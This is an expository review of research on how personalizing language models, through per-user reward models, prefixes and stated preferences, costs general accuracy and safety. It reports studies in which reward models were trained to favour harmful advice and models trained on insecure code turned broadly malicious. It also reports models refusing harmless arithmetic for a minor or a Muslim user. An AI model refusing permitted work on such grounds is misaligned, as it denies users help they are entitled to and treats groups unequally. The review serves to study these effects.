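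Tuning improved preference accuracy by 15 points on both synthetic datasets, from 62 to 77 percent on Personal-LLM and from 51 to 66 percent on P-Soups. Yet the individual models lost 4 points of safety on Personal-LLM and 10 on P-Soups. One likely reason is that the "users" in Personal-LLM are general-purpose reward models, which mostly rank answers as RewardBench does. If so, the loss depends on how far a user's preferences depart from general quality, and disagreement between users is only a rough measure of that. The Personal-LLM user whom the majority vote serves so badly would be a good test case, but the paper gives only one set of RewardBench scores per method and dataset.

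### Newer reward models

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on newer reward models. The closest experiment is a control condition in Puri and Prakash's *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026). They trained Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in each pair were sound, and the more polite one was marked as preferred, much as a user who likes politeness might mark it.

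They then tested the model on 799 new pairs of sound and harmful advice. Before the training, it never scored the harmful answer higher. Afterwards it did so in 9.5 percent of all pairs and 22 percent of the medical ones. The average gap between the two answers' scores shrank from 37 to 3. Politeness may not be the only cause, because the polite answers also tended to be vaguer, and the harmful answers in the test tended to be more reassuring. But on broad questions unrelated to advice, the model tuned for politeness almost never scored the harmful answer higher.

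The same study gives a reason to distrust small changes in benchmark scores. When Puri and Prakash trained the model to prefer harmful financial advice, it chose harmful advice in about 98 percent of the new pairs, but its overall score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell by only 4.8 points.

Newer reward models still need a way to learn personal tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of good answers, only one of which suits the particular user. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, was at most 75.9 percent accurate in any subject area. Reward models built for personalization did worse, with none above 68 percent, although the benchmark has only one question per user and so gives them little to learn from. Adding the user's raw history to the input of general reward models lowered their accuracy. The benchmark measures fit to the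 user, so detecting an alignment tax would require running a general benchmark alongside it.

### How the errors reach a chat model

A damaged reward model can harm the user only if it is used to choose among a chat model's answers, train the chat model, or guide the chat model's output word by word.

Best-of-N sampling, in which a scorer helps choose among several answers, is the easiest case to work out. Suppose a chat model solves a problem correctly 60 percent of the time and writes four independent answers. The scorer approves 84 percent of right answers and 16 percent of wrong ones, and the service picks at random from the approved answers, or from all four if none are approved. With ties broken by a coin flip, this scorer ranks a right answer above a wrong one 84 percent of the time, the same rate as the starting model on RewardBench's Reasoning section.

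Share of answers approved: 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.568

Share of approved answers that are right: 0.504 / 0.568 = 0.887

Chance that it approves none of the four: 0.432⁴ = 0.035

In that last case a random pick is right 22 percent of the time, so the final answer is right 86.4 percent of the time (0.965 × 0.887 + 0.035 × 0.22 = 0.864). If the scorer is weakened to 77 percent, as happened with individual tuning on P-Soups, the result falls to 81.3 percent. At 58 percent, the level of the pooled model, it falls to 66.6 percent.

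The 7-point loss in the reward model becomes a 5-point loss for the user, but even the weakest scorer beats taking a single answer. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) shows that with a completely uninformative scorer, best-of-N falls back to the chat model's own success rate. Results fall below that rate only if the scorer favors wrong answers, which could happen if a user likes short answers and the short ones omit the working. A scorer that ranks the right answer higher only 40 percent of the time would lower the result to 51 percent.

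Generating more answers doesn't close the gap between the two scorers, which reach 88.7 and 83.4 percent with 16 candidates. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that extra candidates make up for right answers that the scorer rejected, but not for wrong answers that it accepted. Real reward models give graded scores, so the outcome depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are right or wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that extra candidates can lower accuracy when the scores of wrong answers vary widely.

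Benchmark scores are a reasonable guide to how well a reward model chooses among several answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices.

The link between a reward model's accuracy and the chat model's quality is much weaker when the reward model is used to train the chat model. Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chat models, as long as the reward model came from the same model lineage as the chat model and had been trained on similar prompts. A loss of 7 or 10 points might therefore make little difference after training, though none of these reward models was tuned to an individual user. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good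 Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N but can be worse for training than a less accurate one.

The shrunken score gaps that Puri and Prakash found may matter here too. Shrinking every gap by the same factor doesn't change which answer best-of-N sampling selects. But in reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty, a gap of 3 instead of 37 makes the penalty about twelve times as strong relative to the reward. Unless the developer rescales the rewards, the chat model would stay closer to its starting point, which would probably reduce both the personalization and the tax.

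Training a chat model for every user takes a lot of computing, and generating many candidate responses is slow. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses personal reward models to guide decoding instead. The team asked chat models to write titles for researchers' abstracts and measured word overlap with the researchers' own titles. With a 7-billion-parameter chat model, a personal reward model with 66 percent accuracy and a shared one with 85 percent gave almost identical overlap, 45.97 and 45.96, compared with 45.46 without guidance. Another personal reward model, also 85 percent accurate, lowered the average to 41.07, with large differences between runs. Putting relevant examples of the user's preferences in the prompt gave 48.90.

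These results make it risky to predict a chat model's losses from its reward model's accuracy, but Rezk and colleagues didn't test mathematics, knowledge or safety. *COPE* (2026) does test a personalized chat model on general abilities. After personalization on 51 interactions, Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly higher on instruction following and school mathematics, and its MMLU score fell from 60.12 to 59.93. All three changes were within one standard deviation. Fifty-one interactions is much less training than the tens of thousands of pairs in P-Soups, and probably closer to the amount of feedback a real user would give.

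## A shared model steered by a personal prefix

Most users give too little feedback to train a good model of their own. A service can instead train one shared chat model on everyone's preference pairs and tell the users apart by their prefixes. Adding a new user then requires only a prefix, with no further training. Dong and colleagues showed with their pooled reward models that pooling without prefixes is risky.

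A prefix is also easy to remove. Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025), in *WikiPersonas*, tuned a shared chat model on prefixed requests and then measured its general abilities with the prefix and without it. Reasoning fell when the prefix was there and mostly recovered when it wasn't. The figures below come from the paper's first version, of May 2025. That November the team took the work to a workshop, EMNLP's *Active and Passive LLM Personalization* (2025), under a title that limits its scope to small models: *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?*

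### Fifty famous people

The researchers wanted users whose preferences an outsider could check, so they used famous people. With GPT-4's help, they drew up 11 "axes" on which people differ, including diet, politics, religion and sports. They then used GPT-4 to list up to five people for each axis. The politics axis has Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and three others. A few people appear on several axes, which leaves 50 "personas". None of the real people took part, so each persona reflects only GPT-4's prediction of what that person would like.

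Half of each persona's questions are personal, meaning GPT-4 predicted that person would ask them. The other half are contested, meaning everyone on an axis gets the same questions but should want different answers. One such question asks for healthier versions of famous dishes from around the world. For Halle Berry, who eats a ketogenic diet, GPT-4 chose a response full of coconut and avocado over a list of vegan dishes.

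Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter chat model, generated 50 responses to each question. To vary them, the researchers prompted it to suggest what kinds of people might be asking and write for one of them. They kept 20 responses that a general-purpose reward model scored about equally, then picked four of these that differed in content. GPT-4 then simulated the persona and chose between responses in three pairwise comparisons. Each persona had 100 preference pairs for training and 100 for testing.

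This procedure probably keeps the tax low. Since both responses in a pair are about equally good by a general standard, training on them seldom rewards a bad answer. Real users, however, may prefer answers that rate lower by that standard, and some of the P-Soups styles call for such answers. The chosen and rejected responses are also about equally long on average, so DPO has little opportunity to use length as a shortcut, although the AI professors, one of the axes, do lean toward long answers.

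Nine friends of the authors checked GPT-4's choices for five of the personas, with ten questions each. They agreed with GPT-4 78 percent of the time, ranging from 70 percent for Joe Biden and Ellen DeGeneres to 95 percent for Trump. The two people who judged each persona agreed moderately with each other, with an average kappa of 0.49 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The labels therefore capture a public image that people only partly agree on.

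For the main experiment, the researchers trained one LoRA adapter with DPO on 40 personas and tested it on the other ten, rotating the groups until every persona had been tested as a new user. They started from Zephyr-7b-sft, an earlier version of Zephyr trained with supervised fine-tuning but not DPO. The responses came from a closely related model, so this setup was closer than the Phi-3-mini experiments to training a model on its own text, which should also keep the tax low.

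### What each prefix adds

Some prefixes are meaningless tags, such as "special_person_tag_3". Others contain two of the user's earlier questions with the preferred answers, or two paragraphs about the user's background and tastes. Zephyr or GPT-4 inferred these paragraphs from a few training examples without knowing who the user was. For comparison, the researchers also tried the person's name, and a description GPT-4 wrote when given the name.

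The table gives accuracy on contested questions when the researchers left the whole axis being tested out of training. For example, the model tested on diet had never trained on the diet personas. A model gets a pair right if it gives the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the other response. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Prefix | Length in words | Accuracy on contested questions |
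|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52% |
| Tag | 1 | 53% |
| Two earlier questions with preferred answers | 563 | 60% |
| Persona that Zephyr inferred | 264 | 60% |
| Persona that GPT-4 inferred | 209 | 64% |
| Name | 2 | 64% |
| Persona that GPT-4 wrote knowing the name | 203 | 67% |

Including the axis in training raised these figures by only one to four points, so most of what the model learned carried over to disagreements it never trained on. The prefix mattered less for personal questions, where accuracy rose from 55 percent without a prefix to 63 percent with the best description.

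A prefix clearly doesn't work better just because it is longer. The longest one did worse than a description less than half as long, although the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers cut every prompt to 512 tokens (after trying longer limits) and the examples in the longest prefix don't fit. The name does well with only two words, but only because the model already knows something about famous people. The 67 percent for descriptions is inflated too, because GPT-4 used the name both to write them and to pick the preferred responses, so the prefix and the labels draw on the same knowledge.

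The inferred personas can be very inaccurate. Zephyr's persona for the actor Ian McKellen was Sarah Johnson, a writer and historian who dresses up as a Roman soldier for reenactments. GPT-4's was an older, possibly retired environmentalist with an interest in botany. By word overlap, Zephyr's descriptions were barely closer to the right person than to a random one (0.23 against 0.22).

A prefix like that raises accuracy to 60 percent, but some of the gain may not be personal. Every prefix in the table except the tag comes with a fixed instruction of about 45 words, which tells the model to cater to what this person might like or agree with and allows it to change its opinion or stance. When Tang and colleagues gave each persona somebody else's prefix, accuracy on contested questions dropped sharply but stayed above the level with no prefix. They suspect that the model had learned something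 from the prefixes' shared wording. A wrong tag, which has hardly any of that wording, gave no such benefit.

The researchers also tested alternatives to the shared model on the ten politics and diet personas. Adding prefixes to untuned Zephyr barely changed its preferences. Training a separate adapter for each persona worked well for that persona but didn't help with the others on contested questions. The amount of data needed also varied widely. The adapter for Trump needed 60 pairs to outperform the untuned model, while the one for Berry needed fewer than 20. With the best description, the shared model did at least as well as the separate adapters on contested questions.

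*Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) supports training on inferred personas with evidence from different data. It uses a language model to infer what sort of person would prefer each response in a pair, including the rejected one, and then trains on the pairs with those descriptions attached. This improved personalization and also worked with descriptions users wrote themselves. It helped users with uncommon tastes more than ordinary preference training did.

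### Written answers

The researchers also compared newly written answers. They took one personal and one contested question per persona, used as the prefix the persona that GPT-4 had inferred, and had GPT-4 judge on the persona's behalf. Each cell shows how often, in percent, the row model's answers beat the column model's.

| | Zephyr, no prefix | Zephyr, prefix | Shared model, no prefix | Shared model, prefix | Average |
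|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, no prefix | – | 55 | 53 | 36 | 48 |
| Zephyr, prefix | 45 | – | 38 | 42 | 42 |
| Shared model, no prefix | 47 | 62 | – | 32 | 47 |
| Shared model, prefix | 64 | 58 | 68 | – | 63 |

With about 100 questions per comparison, the standard error is around 5 points. The shared model with its prefix clearly beat both models without a prefix. Its 58 to 42 lead over untuned Zephyr with the same prefix is less certain. The most important comparison for the tax is between the two models without prefixes. The shared model scored 47 to Zephyr's 53, which is no detectable difference, so removing the prefix also removes the personalization.

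One of the paper's sample questions, written for the persona of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, asks about successful strikes of the past two decades. With the prefix, the shared model opens with enthusiasm for labor rights and workers' power. Without it, the model writes a neutral numbered list much like Zephyr's. The two lists even share a mistake, a six-week strike at John Deere in 2012. (The strike was in 2021.)

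### General abilities with the prefix and without it

Tang and colleagues measured the tax by placing personas inferred by GPT-4 before questions from standard tests. They used personas from three axes (sports, politics and AI professors) and tested each one on a model that hadn't trained on it. They measured reasoning with ARC and PIQA (which asks about everyday physical tasks), factuality with TruthfulQA, and safety with the refusal pairs from RewardBench.

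Scores varied by up to 10 percent between personas, but the paper doesn't report the average loss. Reasoning scores fell for every persona, including the AI professors, as they had in Lee and colleagues' separately trained copies. Safety and factuality scores rose for every persona. Tang and colleagues attribute both gains to GPT-4's labels. This is plausible because GPT-4 chose the preferred responses for all 50 personas, and its own standards could have influenced those choices. But the labels can't fully explain the gain in factuality, because GPT-4's instructions included a worked example in which a persona prefers a false COVID remedy to advice to get vaccinated.

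The shared model's scores on all three kinds of test were closer to Zephyr's without the prefix than with most of the personas. In an appendix, models trained with other prefixes showed the same recovery in reasoning, but their factuality scores did not differ significantly with and without a prefix. The appendix lists the factuality test as OpinionQA, an opinion survey with no correct answers, while the main text lists TruthfulQA. This looks like a slip, but it makes the factuality result harder to rely on.

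The size of the recovery also depends on the model used for comparison. Tuning began from Zephyr-7b-sft, but the paper measures losses against Zephyr-7B-beta, which had been through DPO on general preferences. Of the scores needed to separate the effects of the weights and the prefix, the paper has these:

| General tests | Without prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7b-sft, the actual starting model | missing | missing |
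| Zephyr-7B-beta, the comparison model | reported | missing |
| Shared model | reported | reported |

If Zephyr-7b-sft scored two points higher on reasoning than Zephyr-7B-beta, a shared model that matched Zephyr-7B-beta without its prefix would still have lost two points from tuning. If Zephyr-7b-sft scored lower, tuning might have improved reasoning. Measuring the drop from adding the prefix to the shared model avoids this problem, because both scores come from the same weights. The evidence that removing the prefix recovers some reasoning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it recovers nearly all of it.

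The cause of the drop is unclear because there are no scores for the untuned model with a prefix. Two paragraphs about a tennis player before a science question might distract any 7-billion-parameter model, tuned or not. The fixed instruction to give the answer this person would like or agree with may also lower scores, since a multiple-choice test gives credit only for the correct answer. Running Zephyr-7b-sft on the same tests with the same prefixes would show, with little compute, how much of the drop was there before tuning.

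These tests probably also miss some damage, because none of them has the model write anything. If a persona led the model to skip steps or answer a harmful request, the scores would not show it.

All the tax figures come from Zephyr, a small model whose original version dates from 2023. The researchers repeated the preference tests on three other models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and a good description improved accuracy on new personas by 9 points in each. These results support the benefit of prefixes beyond Zephyr, but they are little evidence of how much general capability those models lose.

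### Why the change might stay with the prefix

DPO with a prefix uses the same m as before, except that every probability now depends on the prefix as well as the request. The loss includes no requests without a prefix, so training doesn't directly change the answers to those requests, but it doesn't protect them either. The same weights produce the answers with and without a prefix, so a change that helps with one could easily affect the other.

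The contested questions probably limit the spillover. Suppose that one persona prefers the ketogenic recipes to the vegan ones and another prefers the reverse, and that training changes the model in a way that ignores the prefix. If βm is 1 for the first persona, it must be −1 for the second. The two losses are

−log σ(1) − log σ(−1) = 0.313 + 1.313 = 1.626

An unchanged model has m = 0 for both personas and a total loss of 2 × 0.693 = 1.386, so the change has increased the loss. To satisfy both users, a change must depend on the prefix. If the model favors the ketogenic recipes after the first prefix and the vegan ones after the second, βm can be 1 for both personas, and the total loss falls to 0.626.

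This pressure disappears where all the personas agree. If all 50 prefer careful answers because GPT-4 does, then making the shared model more careful lowers the loss for all of them, and that change should remain when the prefix is removed. The factuality scores in the appendix fit this prediction, since they were about the same with and without the prefix. The safety score fits less well, because it moved back toward Zephyr's when the prefix was removed.

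The fixed instruction could explain the difference. It appears in every training request that has a description, so the model can learn to apply a shared change only when the instruction is present, with the same training loss as applying it everywhere. The experiment with the wrong prefixes suggests that some of this happened. If so, a service that deletes the description but keeps the instruction would recover only part of the lost reasoning ability. A run with the instruction and an empty description would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

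### Training with an instruction and then removing it

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses the same technique to reduce unwanted behavior. It trains models on examples that contain a bad trait, each preceded by an instruction that asks for the trait. At test time the researchers leave the instruction out, and the model shows less of the trait than it would after ordinary training on the same examples. In one experiment the examples were code with security holes. Training on such code can make a model malicious on unrelated topics. An instruction that mentioned "malice" prevented almost all of this malicious behavior, and one that only mentioned being "evil" worked somewhat less well.

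*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal reason why this works. Suppose that the training signal favors a response so strongly that a fully trained model would write it with probability 0.1, and that the model now writes it with probability 0.001. Training then has to supply a change in log-probability of

log(0.1 / 0.001) = 4.6

Now put an instruction in front that asks for this kind of response and raises the model's probability to 0.05 before any training. The change still needed is

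log(0.1 / 0.05) = 0.7

The instruction supplies the other 3.9. This leaves little for the model to learn in training, so the model changes less, and most of the behavior disappears when the instruction is removed.

This probably explains little of the WikiPersonas result. For DPO, the instruction would have to steer the model toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one before training, and the prefixes hardly did this in untuned Zephyr. The WikiPersonas loss also computes p_old with the prefix in place, so m starts at zero however well the prefix already works. Disagreement between the personas seems the more likely cause. If so, a service whose users mostly agree would see little of the same benefit, even with well-written prefixes.

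The inoculation work does help explain why a name works as a prefix and a tag doesn't. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model that somebody called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob." then worked as the instruction when they trained the model on Spanish text. A name can stand for a behavior once the model associates the two. Zephyr had no associations with "special_person_tag_3", and 100 pairs per persona apparently weren't enough to create any, since the tag did little even for personas in the training set.

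Removing the instruction doesn't delete what the model learned, however. *Inoculation Prompting* describes how other prompts can bring a trait back fairly easily. In the models trained on insecure code, the prompt "You write secure code" brought back some of the malicious behavior, although it is an instruction to do the opposite. A passing remark might have the same effect on a personalized model. If someone mentions being vegan in an arithmetic problem about a shopping list, the model could show some of what it learned from prefixes about vegans, including any loss of reasoning ability. Nobody has tested this on WikiPersonas, and a test would need only a few hundred questions.

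The general format of a request can act as a trigger too. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning on two tasks, one of which is following instructions. Models trained with the inoculation prompt got better at following instructions whether or not the prompt was present. But misbehavior came to depend partly on the format of that task. When the researchers added a set of instructions to every test question, misbehavior rose steeply in models trained without protection and barely changed in those trained with the inoculation prompt. If skills learned with a prompt can carry over to requests without it, losses of skill might too. The recovery of reasoning in WikiPersonas is some evidence against that, within the limits of its comparison model.

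A more direct way to confine a change is to include requests without the prefix in the training data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) puts the instruction only on examples that contain the unwanted trait. The clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements, or prompts that reverse or reject the instruction. According to the paper, this narrows the range of prompts that trigger the trait and preserves the traits the developer wants. For personalization, a developer could mix in ordinary questions with no prefix and apply Lee and colleagues' anchor loss to them. This would train the model to keep its general behavior when the prefix is absent, even on preferences that all the users share. The model would still need separate protection on questions with the prefix, where every persona in WikiPersonas lost reasoning ability.

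## Tests that state preferences in the prompt of an untuned model

Several studies measure the accuracy of an untuned model with a prefix, a score missing from the WikiPersonas experiments. Any loss they find comes from the prefix alone. Anyone can incur this loss, because services such as ChatGPT let users write down preferences that accompany every request.

### Answers broken and answers gained

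Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, built PERG, a test of 7,208 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA. They paired each question with a preference about presentation, such as concise answers, practical examples or cultural context. GPT-4o-mini drafted the preferences, and one of the researchers kept a few dozen that suited a whole dataset and shouldn't change any answer. The system prompt told the model to be factually accurate and to tailor its answer to the preference. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling explains little of any change in their answers.

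The breakage rate was 5.0 percent for GPT-4.1, 11.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 26.3 percent for Mistral-7B. The drop in accuracy is smaller because some wrong answers also become right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and stating a preference makes 8 of those answers wrong but corrects 8 of the other 20. The breakage rate is 10 percent, but accuracy is still 80 percent.

Okite and colleagues also report "performance variation", which makes it possible to work out the gains. Of the questions a model gets right at least once, it is the share that the model doesn't get right both times. In the example, the model gets 72 questions right both times and 88 right at least once, so the variation is 1 − 72/88 = 18.2 percent. If b is the breakage rate and v is the variation, then for each question the model originally got right

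gained = (1 − b) / (1 − v) − 1

net loss = b − gained

In the example, gained is 0.9/0.818 − 1 = 0.1, which cancels the breakage exactly. Applying the formula to PERG's published rates gives these results per 100 questions that each model originally got right:

| Model | Broken | Gained | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 19.6 | 11.5 | 8.1 |
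| GPT-4o-mini | 11.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 16.0 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 16.7 | 19.9 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 10.6 | 27.0 | −16.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B changed more than three times as many right answers to wrong ones as GPT-4.1 did, but its overall accuracy fell slightly less. Users would still notice that it is hard to rely on, because a remark about style made it change one right answer in six. Mistral-7B's loss of nearly 14 points is large by either measure.

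The last two rows are reasoning models, and their gains look too large to come from knowing how a user likes things explained. Without the preference, these models may often have failed to give a usable answer. Some evidence for this is that the DeepSeek model was one of only two that left out the letter of the chosen option less often when a preference was present. In 8 of the 12 models compared, a preference made such omissions at least 40 percent more common. Okite and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to match answers without a letter to an option, so these mostly aren't counted as errors in PERG, and the measured tax would have been larger with a stricter grader.

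Multiple-choice questions may also understate the loss. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote out solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, adding preferences to the prompt made 23.8 percent of its right answers wrong. The same formula gives a net loss of 4.6 per 100, compared with 0.8 on the multiple-choice questions.

### Which preferences break answers

Okite and colleagues also tried preferences that had nothing to do with the question. They put five in the prompt at once, including a liking for vegan skincare and a dislike of team-building retreats. (Two of the five contradict each other, since one asks for scheduled classes and another for self-paced study.) These are the breakage rates on MMLU, in percent:

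| Model | One relevant preference | Five irrelevant preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.0 | 21.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 21.4 |
| Janus-7B | 24.7 | 51.3 |

For most of these models, breakage depends little on whether the preference is relevant. Much of it may come from having any extra text in the prompt, or from the instruction to tailor the answer. PERG has no control with neutral text of the same length, which would help separate these causes. Janus-7B, a Mistral model fine-tuned on a wide range of user preferences, is an exception. Irrelevant preferences disrupted it far more than relevant ones did, so training a model to pay attention to preferences apparently doesn't teach it which ones to ignore.

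Larger models usually broke fewer answers. The rate fell from 16.8 percent in the smaller Llama model to 5.6 in the larger one, from 10.8 in Gemma-2-9B to 7.6 in Gemma-2-27B, and from 26.3 in Mistral-7B to 17.3 in Mixtral. With thinking off, Qwen3's rate rose from 16.4 percent at 8 billion parameters to 19.6 at 32 billion. The two Llama models had almost the same net loss, so the larger one is more consistent but doesn't have a lower alignment tax.

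The type of preference mattered most on TruthfulQA. Preferences for short, plain answers turned the fewest correct answers into wrong ones, and preferences for context or examples turned more. When no preference was stated, one model answered correctly that a cat can die only once. When the user wanted context and background, it chose "A cat has nine lives" and explained that this is a popular saying. The researchers suspect that such preferences make models overthink. A request for background may also lead the model to bring up the myth that the question is about.

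A preference can also change the answer more directly. On a question about where people have to carry books all day, a model that had correctly chosen "university" switched to "large city" for a user who disliked uncreative responses. It answered with a story about a book-loving superhero, and a city was a better setting for the story.

On MMLU, no type of preference was consistently worse than the others, so brevity isn't the main cause of breakage in PERG. Missing reasoning steps don't seem to be the main cause either. An instruction to think step by step lowered Mistral-7B's breakage rate from 26.3 to 17.6 percent, but the rates for both Llama models and Mixtral rose slightly.

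### Twenty preferences at once

PERG's main test uses one preference per question, but in *PREFDISCO*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) gave models about twenty. They used language models to invent 100 users, each with an age, an occupation, a personality and areas of expertise. For each problem, a user also had a profile of preferences, each with ratings for how much of something the user wanted and how important that preference was.

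The researchers tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 100 problems from each of ten benchmarks, with ten users per problem. Average accuracy was 65.2 percent with no information about the user, 61.8 percent with the full profile in the system prompt, and 60.1 percent when the model had to find out the preferences by asking. Two-thirds of the 5.1-point loss therefore occurred even when the model was given the profile and didn't have to ask.

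The models could ask questions for up to five turns but asked only about 1.5 on average. In 29 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, the resulting answers suited the user less well than generic ones. In these cases, users may have lost some accuracy without getting answers that suited them better.

The effect varied widely by subject. Accuracy fell by 12.1 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and rose by 5.4 percent on CommonsenseQA. The paper reports a loss of 3.5 percent for mathematics as a whole, so AIME is an extreme case.

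Li and colleagues conjecture that the models' training causes the losses in mathematics. Developers train leading models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which rewards a narrow set of reliable methods. A preference can rule those methods out, as when a beginner needs a solution without calculus. The model then has to use a method it was trained on less.

One of the paper's sample profiles, for a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi, shows how this could happen. It comes with a problem about percentages at a school party. The profile's 23 entries include visual explanations, trial and error, gardening analogies and little familiarity with algebra. Without the profile, Claude 3.5 Haiku solved the problem with algebra. To suit this user, it would have to solve the problem another way or explain the algebra very differently.

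The evidence for the conjecture is weaker than Li and colleagues suggest. They forced models to ask exactly two, four or eight questions and found that results in mathematics and science still got worse while social reasoning improved. They interpret this as a sign that models have trouble combining preferences with formal reasoning. But the experiment measured how well the answers suited the user, and a correct answer can still suit its user badly. A better test would give the profile to models with heavy reinforcement learning on mathematics, such as o3, and models with less of it, such as GPT-4o, and compare how much accuracy each group loses.

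Shorter answers probably don't explain the loss. The flower arranger wants an extremely detailed explanation with a clear sequence of steps, so following that profile should make the answer longer.

Prompt length may explain part of the accuracy loss. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, told models to act as an expert and varied the length of the description. MMLU accuracy was 71.6 percent without a description, 68.0 with the shortest and 66.3 with the longest. The shortest description was therefore enough to cause 3.6 of the 5.3 points of loss. Length also can't explain why CommonsenseQA scores rose with profiles of about twenty entries.

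The number of demands is another possible cause, because a model that has to think of gardening analogies while solving an equation has more chances to make a mistake. Both studies tested GPT-4.1, which lost only about 1 answer in 100 with PERG's single preference, although PERG's questions are also easier than AIME's. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing profiles that change only the wording with equally long profiles that rule out a method. If Li and colleagues are right, the profiles that rule out a method should cause most of the loss. If the number of demands is the cause, both kinds should lower accuracy. In either case, solving the problem before looking at the preferences should help, which is how Okite and colleagues' Pref-Aligner, discussed later, works.

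### Telling the model who the user is

A prefix that states no preference can also affect accuracy. Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, added one fact about the user to the prompt, as in "You are a helpful assistant. I am a minor." They tried 31 identities covering age, religion, race, gender, sexuality, disability and political affiliation. They measured accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K and a programming test, and safety as the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response.

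Stating the user's identity lowered GPT-3.5's MMLU accuracy but raised GPT-4o's. Mixtral's accuracy fell a lot with every identity. Safety often improved, most consistently when the user was a minor, but it tended to fall when the user was non-binary.

To compare models, the researchers calculated how far the scores for individual identities typically lie from the average over all identities. For Llama-3.1-8B, the spread was 1.45 points in accuracy and 1.34 in safety, and the two combine as

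√(1.45² + 1.34²) ≈ 2.0

In the main results, open models scored between 1.63 and 4.76. The score measures unequal treatment of users and can miss a tax entirely, since a model that lost ten points for every user would score zero.

Some of the differences in accuracy may be noise, since the MMLU sample had only 285 questions. Over three runs without an identity, GPT-3.5 scored 69.6 percent, with a confidence interval of plus or minus 2.4 points. Its scores for 12 of the 31 identities were outside that range. But the researchers ran each identity only once, with random sampling, so more of these scores would fall outside the range by chance than if they had averaged several runs.

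It's hard to name one group that always loses accuracy. With GPT-3.5, the identities "African", "man" and "straight" had some of the lowest accuracy in their categories on both MMLU and GSM8K. With Llama-2-70B, accuracy fell for Caucasian and Asian users.

Safety differed more clearly between groups when the prompt said that the model "must tailor" its responses to the user's background and experiences than when it only stated the user's identity. With that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B's safety score was 85 percent for Caucasian users and 62 percent for Hispanic users. The overall spread in safety was 5.41 points, about four times as large as with the identity alone.

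Caution can also make a model less accurate. When the user was a minor, Llama-3-8B refused to work out how many votes the loser of a class election received and advised the child to ask a trusted adult. Another model refused a Muslim user's arithmetic problem about renovating and selling a house, on the grounds that it promoted fraud. Answers gradually became safer and less accurate as the number of identities combined in a prefix rose from two to ten. Telling Llama-3.1-8B that its reasoning shouldn't depend on the user's identity cut the combined spread from 3.53 to 1.84, but such instructions often lowered overall accuracy.

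*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) finds that users' identities also affect how models reason about code. References to the user's nationality were 21.6 percentage points more common in the models' written reasoning than in their final responses, so a user who reads only the response would miss many of them. Signs of the user's identity were less common on harder problems, but this result doesn't show whether the code was any worse.

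Users' writing style may create a more consistent performance gap than their stated identity. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) rewrites requests in the style of different kinds of users and gives them to nine models that operate a computer. All nine completed less of the work for every group of users, with the smallest drop for experts. Satisfaction was lowest for senior users with seven of the models. These users got worse results without having asked for personalization.

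### Giving the model a role

Many people begin a prompt by telling the model to be a physicist or a lawyer, hoping for better answers. These persona prompts describe the model rather than the user, but they are a similar kind of prefix, and researchers have studied them for longer. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) concluded that personas in system prompts don't improve performance. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert personas often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm, but that irrelevant details such as a name or a favorite color often lowered performance, even in the largest models.

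One possible explanation for the mixed results, from Hu and colleagues, is that a persona helps with what a model learned during instruction tuning, such as format and tone, but interferes with facts and skills from pretraining. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades written answers out of 10, personas raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 and lowered coding scores by the same amount. Assigning the role of a safety monitor raised refusals of attacks on one test from 53.2 to 70.9 percent. The explanation fits the losses on MMLU, but it fits the PrefDisco results less well, because scores rose on CommonsenseQA, which also depends on knowledge from pretraining.

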